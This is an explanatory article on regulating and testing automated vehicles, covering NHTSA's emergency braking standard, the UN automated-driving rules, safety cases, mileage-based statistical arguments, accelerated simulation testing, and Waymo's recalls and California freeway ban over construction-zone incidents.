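NHTSA kept both false-activation tests. In the first, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick, like those used to cover trenches at roadworks. In the second, it drives between two stationary vehicles 4.5 metres apart. In both tests, the system may add no more than 0.25g of braking to whatever the driver applies. That is about 2.5 m/s², roughly a third of the hard braking in the earlier stopping-distance example. The agency acknowledged that the two tests are "by no means comprehensive" and set only a minimum. It can still treat excessive false braking as a safety defect.

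NHTSA reached the same conclusion about documentation as Applied Intuition. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, health and insurance groups, had objected that documents should supplement tests, not replace them. The carmaker FCA had objected that a federal standard should judge only the finished vehicle. NHTSA preferred to test the product and left out the documentation requirement, but said that process documents are useful and that it can ask for them in an investigation. It also left out the data-recording requirement.

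### The braking standard since 2024

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Toyota, Volkswagen and the small manufacturer Glickenhaus petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the new standard, FMVSS 127. In November 2024, NHTSA granted parts of the petitions but left the standard largely unchanged, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The Alliance's president called the decision "disastrous".

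The agency has now moved closer to the carmakers' position on timing. On 24 November 2026 it proposed to extend major manufacturers' compliance deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The change is not final, although the title of NHTSA's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests it is. The public will have 60 days to comment once the Federal Register publishes the proposal. NHTSA also wants to clarify how far test speeds may vary and to add procedures for checking that a car warns its driver when the system fails. None of the changes it listed would introduce virtual tests.

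NHTSA based the delay on preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. A faster car has to decide to brake when it is farther from an obstacle. With the same half-second delay and braking force as in the earlier example, a car needs 42 metres to stop from 80 km/h and 19 metres from 50 km/h, so its sensors must recognise the obstacle from more than twice as far away. Volkswagen and Porsche warned NHTSA in 2023 that such early decisions could lead to more unnecessary braking, and the agency is now asking for data on this.

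Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary. The group noted that 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency braking, and it found the decision hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the arrival of autonomous vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking. The 90% figure includes many cars whose systems could not pass the new tests. The group's second point is stronger, because a driverless car also has to recognise a pedestrian in the dark and has no driver to brake if it fails to.

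### Perfect perception in Euro NCAP's tests

Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, has given simulation a larger role than NHTSA has. Its March 2025 virtual-testing protocol lets carmakers assume perfect perception. In the example of the child and the van, the simulator could give the braking software the child's exact position and speed as soon as the child came into view. The test would then show whether the software decides to brake in time and whether the brakes can stop the car, and it could catch a programming error that delays the brake command.

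A simulation that assumes perfect sensors would not show whether the camera can pick out a half-hidden child in low sun. It would also leave out the 4.2 metres that the slow camera added in the earlier example. False activation often begins with perception errors too, such as a radar mistaking a steel plate for a stopped car, and the simulation would miss those.

The assumption is useful because models of cameras and radars are difficult to build and validate, and leaving them out lets engineers test the braking decisions in isolation. Someone then has to test perception separately, with real sensors. Those tests matter a great deal for pedestrians because, by NHTSA's figures, 77% of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark.

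### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. The rules come in two parallel texts. Authorities that grant type approval can apply a UN Regulation, while countries with other systems, such as the United States, can base their own law on a global technical regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would probably take effect about a month later.

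GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the main duties in the global text. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures it uses to control risk over the vehicle's life. It must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must write a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, and after sale it must monitor its vehicles and report on their performance.

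The UN rules thus require evidence from simulation, which is close to what Applied Intuition had asked of NHTSA three years earlier. They also add a requirement missing from its submission, that manufacturers show their test environments, including virtual tools, meet credibility criteria. A manufacturer could not get approval on simulated results alone, because it also needs evidence from proving grounds and real-world trials, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains.

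The system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. This is much broader than avoiding a dummy on a track at a set speed, and an authority needs considerable expertise to judge whether a manufacturer has met the requirement. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the rules on authorities' competence would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from another country. The United Kingdom's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. Countries that apply a UN Regulation generally accept each other's approvals, so one authority's judgement of a simulator can determine whether a vehicle goes on sale in many places. China's representative said that her country's regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions.

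### What the United States has decided so far

The United States voted for the UN rules, but the vote did not change American law. In its July 2026 notice, *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, NHTSA reported that it had begun work in March on its own performance requirements for automated driving systems. It expects to issue them as one or more federal safety standards. By law, such standards must be practicable, state their requirements in objective terms, and use objective test procedures.

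A safety case fits awkwardly into that system because two qualified assessors can disagree about whether its evidence is sufficient, while anyone can check whether a vehicle touched a dummy on a track. NHTSA may find a way to combine the two, for example by requiring a safety case and testing some of its claims on a track. But its 2024 reasons for rejecting virtual compliance tests would still apply to any simulated results it had to verify itself.

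For now, NHTSA learns about automated driving largely from what happens on the road. A revised order on crash reporting took effect in June 2025. From then until the end of the year, the agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 driver assistance. By July 2026, its contacts with companies under the revised order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The reports give the agency evidence from real vehicles, but only after something has gone wrong. The crash counts do not show how safe the systems are, because they do not include the distance driven.

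On 30 July 2026 NHTSA announced a consortium called A2SCEND, which will develop performance standards for autonomous vehicles with an affiliate of the engineering society SAE. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reported that the federal government is providing $5 million over three years. The consortium's standards are meant to inform a single national standard, but they will not bind anyone unless a regulator or Congress adopts them. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that the consortium should not replace binding requirements made through the normal federal process. The objection has some force, since that process requires NHTSA to publish its proposals and answer comments, which is why Applied Intuition got a reasoned reply to its 2023 submission.

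Congress has considered a different approach in the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill that would require a manufacturer-led safety case for autonomous passenger vehicles and override state and local bans on them. The bill had not passed as of summer 2026. A House committee left it out of a large transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, but approved similar safety-case language for autonomous trucks as part of that bill. The Eno Center thought Congress was unlikely to pass a law on autonomous passenger vehicles in the current session.

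A manufacturer's safety case and a federal performance standard differ mainly in who decides what counts as safe enough. Under a performance standard, NHTSA sets the test and the pass mark. With a safety case, the manufacturer chooses much of the evidence and argues that it is sufficient, so the outcome depends on whether anyone independent has the access and authority to reject the case. Applied Intuition has a stake in this choice because it develops driverless trucks and sells software for writing safety cases. In 2023 the company objected that documents prove performance less well than tests do, which is a good reason to require physical tests alongside the safety case.

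## Can simulation replace real-world testing?

The UN rules ask for simulated, track and road evidence together, while NHTSA enforces its braking standard on a track alone. The case for giving simulation a much larger share of this work has four premises:

1. Serious crashes are too rare for a developer to prove a car's safety by driving it on real roads.
2. A simulator can produce the rare dangerous situations in large numbers.
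3. The car behaves on the road as it did in the simulator.
4. The simulated scenarios include the ones that cause harm.

Applied Intuition itself has called simulation a complement to physical tests. Even as a complement, simulation is useful only where its assumptions hold, so each one still needs checking.

### How many miles it takes

Suppose a car causes deaths at a constant rate of F per mile. The probability that it drives n miles without causing one is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for a very small F is almost exactly e^(−Fn). A developer who wants to claim, with confidence C, that the true rate is below F must drive far enough that a car with rate F would have had only a 1 − C chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 1 − C gives

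n = −ln(1 − C) / F

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is below the human rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

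Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the required distance is shorter. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives about 3.9 million injury-free miles. Before a car goes into service, road driving can therefore prove a good deal about injuries but very little about deaths.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the RAND distance. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, and 82% fewer involving any injury. Its comparison uses crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety separately analyzed about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers,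 although the rate in Austin was higher, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people on city streets than human drivers would have.

Waymo's comparison does not settle the question about deaths. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has limited mileage, whereas RAND's death rate covers all American roads.

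Adding up the miles is also problematic because the formula assumes that F never changes, but Waymo keeps releasing new software. Lorenzo Strigini made this point on a mailing list for safety engineers, writing that the RAND calculation holds only if the system and its pattern of use stay the same (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten software releases each drove 27 million miles without a death. If all ten count as the same car, the developer can claim a death rate below 1.1 per 100 million miles. If the newest release counts only on its own miles, the limit is 11 per 100 million, ten times the human rate. Successive releases have much in common, so the right limit lies somewhere in between, but the mileage is not enough to determine where.

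Waymo defends pooling by arguing that smaller groups contain too few crashes to compare, and points out that researchers also pool different manufacturers' emergency braking systems. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service's record so far. For each new release, Waymo relies on its safety case until injury data accumulate on the road. Over 5 million miles, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes at Waymo's benchmark rate, and Waymo's cars would have about three at their own average rate. If a fleet drives millions of miles a week, its injury crashes would show within weeks that a release had badly deteriorated, but only after the public had been exposed to it.

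### Making rare crashes common

A developer can avoid most of the waiting by making dangerous situations more frequent in a simulator and correcting for it afterwards, a statistical method called importance sampling. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 100,000 ordinary simulated drives, and engineers change the simulator so that it happens in one of every ten. They then count each resulting crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash. On average, the estimate matches the one from the unchanged simulator but takes far fewer runs.

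In real traffic, the hard part is choosing which vehicle should do what, and when. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to make this choice. Most moments in traffic carry no information about crashes, so the researchers removed them from the training data, discarding 99.3% of the time steps in one trial. The surrounding cars then drove like recorded human drivers, except that selected cars at selected moments made a hostile move with a probability the network had learned.

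In the basic experiment, the tested car drove 400 metres along a simulated two-lane highway. In ordinary simulated traffic it crashed about 1.6 times in every 10 million tests, so estimating its crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests. With the hostile traffic it crashed about once every 310 tests, and after weighting, the researchers got the same crash rate from an average of 91,000 tests, about 2,100 times fewer. They also ran a real car with open-source driving software on two test tracks while a simulator supplied virtual traffic around it. Across the experiments, the method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

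The researchers call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they match, on average, those from ordinary simulated traffic. If the simulated drivers leave larger gaps than real drivers, the accelerated test will produce the same wrong crash rate as the ordinary simulation in less time. According to NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, they also focused on moving objects and the shape of the road, and left weather for later extensions.

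*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two search methods applied to a commercial self-driving truck system. Both found failures where ordinary random testing found none, and the researchers could trace groups of failures to particular flaws in the truck's perception software. Such results are useful even if the simulator is imperfect, because engineers can try to reproduce a suspected failure on a track. A search that finds no failures is less informative, because its value depends on how realistic the simulator is.

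*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an independent tester use accelerated traffic to examine cars before large-scale release. The car would first take something like a driving test, with set exercises such as following another car or reacting to one that cuts in. It would then drive in the accelerated traffic so the tester could estimate its crash rate. The tester would not need access to the manufacturer's software, which removes one of NHTSA's objections to virtual compliance tests, at least if the real car takes part. The tester would still have to show that the traffic is realistic.

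The same researchers cite a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes occurred without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A developer who simulates only unusual situations could therefore miss most of the crashes that happen.

### From the simulator to the road

Simulated results can depart from the road in how the vehicle moves, in what its sensors detect and in how other people behave.

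Vehicle motion is the easiest part of a simulation to check, using track measurements like those in the stopping-distance example. Feng and colleagues avoided much of the problem by using a real car in their track experiments. But the other cars existed only in the simulator, so a camera or radar could not detect them.

Sensor data is harder to simulate. Many developers now use neural simulators, which learn the appearance of a street from recorded camera and laser data and then generate what the sensors would have received from a different position. This can reproduce a real street more faithfully than a scene built by hand, but the recording contains only what the original car's sensors picked up. If the tested car swerves to the left, the simulator has to generate the side of a parked van that no camera recorded. If engineers add a child to the scene, it also has to generate the right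 shadows and glare. A simulator that matches the original drive very closely can still be wrong about the altered drive that engineers want to test.

A practical way to measure the difference between simulation and reality is to stage the same scene in both, run the same perception software on each, and compare the distances at which it first detects a pedestrian. Judging how realistic the images look to a person is less useful, because the software can be affected by details that a person misses and may be unaffected by obvious flaws.

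Other road users cause a different problem because they react to the tested car. A traffic model trained on ordinary driving has little data on crashes, the events that matter most for safety testing. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which looks up real crashes resembling the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. It treats a crash as a process that develops over time, so that the events before the impact are realistic too. This should produce more believable crashes, but it is less clear that it would give the right crash rate, because crash records don't show how often people behave the same way without crashing.

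Published tests often don't account for how frequently situations occur in real traffic. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises evaluations that report failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect outcomes on the road. One example is the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software in simulation, which adds up failures from ordinary and critical test cases with no explanation of how the mix relates to real traffic. The ranking can show which software did better on those tests, but not how often it would crash on the road.

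Waymo's published work allows a rough comparison between simulated and real-world results. The company reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with its own driving system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The later road record, with 95% fewer serious crashes, is consistent with these results, but it is a weak check on the simulator because the two figures count different things. The reconstructions also include only crashes that people had, so they cannot reveal mistakes that a human driver would rarely make.

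### The scenarios nobody listed

The last premise is easiest to examine as a sum. For each scenario i, let eᵢ be the exposure, meaning how often a car meets the scenario in a given distance, and pᵢ the probability that it then crashes. The total risk is

risk = Σ eᵢpᵢ + u

where u is the risk from scenarios that nobody put on the list. ISO 21448 would class these as unknown and hazardous. In the following invented example, a developer has listed three scenarios and simulated each of them:

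| Scenario | Encounters per 100 million miles | Crash probability in simulation | Predicted crashes | Actual crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in closely | 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A child steps out from behind a van | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Roadworks close the lane | 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scenarios nobody listed | Unknown | Not simulated | 0 | 1.0 |
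| **Total** | | | **2.0** | **4.0** |

Suppose the developer simulates the child scenario 100,000 times and sees 100 crashes. Chance makes that estimate uncertain by about 20% either way, so the predicted figure lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With 10 million runs, the uncertainty falls to 2%, for a range of 0.49 to 0.51. But the simulated camera handles low sun better than the real one, and the true figure is 1.5. The extra runs make the developer more certain of an estimate that is a third of the true figure. They also don't account for the unlisted scenarios, which cause a quarter of the actual crashes.

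A long list of scenarios can also contain few distinct ones. In one set that *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* examined, only four of the 52 scenarios were distinct. The other 48 repeated them with changes to objects that did not affect the car's decisions.

Road driving supplies the exposures, reveals errors in the crash probabilities and sometimes turns up a scenario nobody had thought of, but it cannot show that no others remain. If test cars drive 10 million miles without meeting a new kind of hazard, developers can be 95% confident, using the RAND formula, only that such hazards appear fewer than about 30 times per 100 million miles. If the car crashed in even one of every ten of them, there could be about three crashes per 100 million miles, nearly as many as the actual total in the example. Developers therefore have to keep watching for new hazards after release.

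Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes shows that a known scenario can still cause problems. After 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026, Waymo filed a recall and kept its cars off highways until it could update the software (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Some cars had driven past signs marking the ramp as closed (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). By the autumn the cars were back on freeways. On 5 November (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*), three of them entered an active construction closure on Route 101.

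California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the entries had continued despite earlier restrictions and corrections, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The department also pointed to a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were holding back traffic. Waymo suspended freeway driving in its other markets too. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported on 23 November that Waymo had then filed two more recalls, one of them for closed freeway lanes, and was still working on the remedy for that one.

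After the spring incidents, Waymo knew about closed lanes as a scenario, whether or not it had simulated them before. The November entries mean either that the corrected software failed more often than the company expected or that these closures differed from the ones it had corrected for. In the formula, the error was in a crash probability or in how broadly the developer had defined the scenario. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, so they would not have appeared in its injury statistics. A developer can therefore have a very low crash rate even if its cars repeatedly drive into places where people are working.

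A similar question concerns school buses. NHTSA is investigating whether a late-2025 software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, because most of the violations came after it. In both cases, driving on public roads provided evidence about whether a fix worked, which the company's pre-release tests had not.

### Which tests simulation can replace

Simulation can replace a particular physical test when engineers have compared the two in very similar conditions. If simulated and measured stopping distances agree at 40 and 50 km/h on a dry road, a physical test at 45 km/h would add little. The case for simulation is weaker in conditions that nobody has tested physically, and Euro NCAP's perfect-perception tests leave out the sensors.

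Simulation can also replace most of the volume of testing, and developers already commonly use it this way. Applied Intuition advises mature programmes to run most of their tests virtually. The mileage calculation supports that advice, since no test fleet could drive long enough to meet enough dangerous situations to compare every new version of the software. It is less clear how much this reduces the road driving a developer still needs. Accelerated methods have a known correction within a simulator, but *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of the research, found no work that calculated how many real miles a developer could save by choosing more challenging test routes. It suggests that importance sampling could provide the calculation.

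The developers discussed here do not propose replacing all road evidence with simulation. Waymo relies on simulation in its safety research, but *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the company moving into new areas through closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. A simulator alone cannot supply the exposures or reveal what is missing from the list.

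Developers have a serious objection to requiring extensive road evidence before release. If the new cars are already safer than human drivers, people will die in crashes that an earlier release would have prevented. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled this choice and found that releasing a slightly safer system early could prevent more harm than waiting years for a much better one. But the model starts with a system known to be safer, and the dispute is about how to know that. Kalra and Paddock responded to their mileage figures by calling for new test methods together with regulations that can change as evidence comes in. They expected some uncertainty to remain and did not conclude that simulation would remove it.

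Safety engineers such as Philip Koopman, who helped develop UL 4600, approach the problem through the safety case, in which simulated results count only as far as the developer can justify relying on them. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wants binding tests, with documents only as a supplement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that passing a few fixed scenarios is weak evidence of the overall crash rate, but they keep the fixed exercises in their proposal as a check on basic competence. If most crashes happen in ordinary conditions, a physical test of ordinary skills is worth requiring even though it cannot measure the risk of a death. California has been more flexible with Waymo. Before Waymo's cars return to the state's freeways, the company must give the state sufficient evidence that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.
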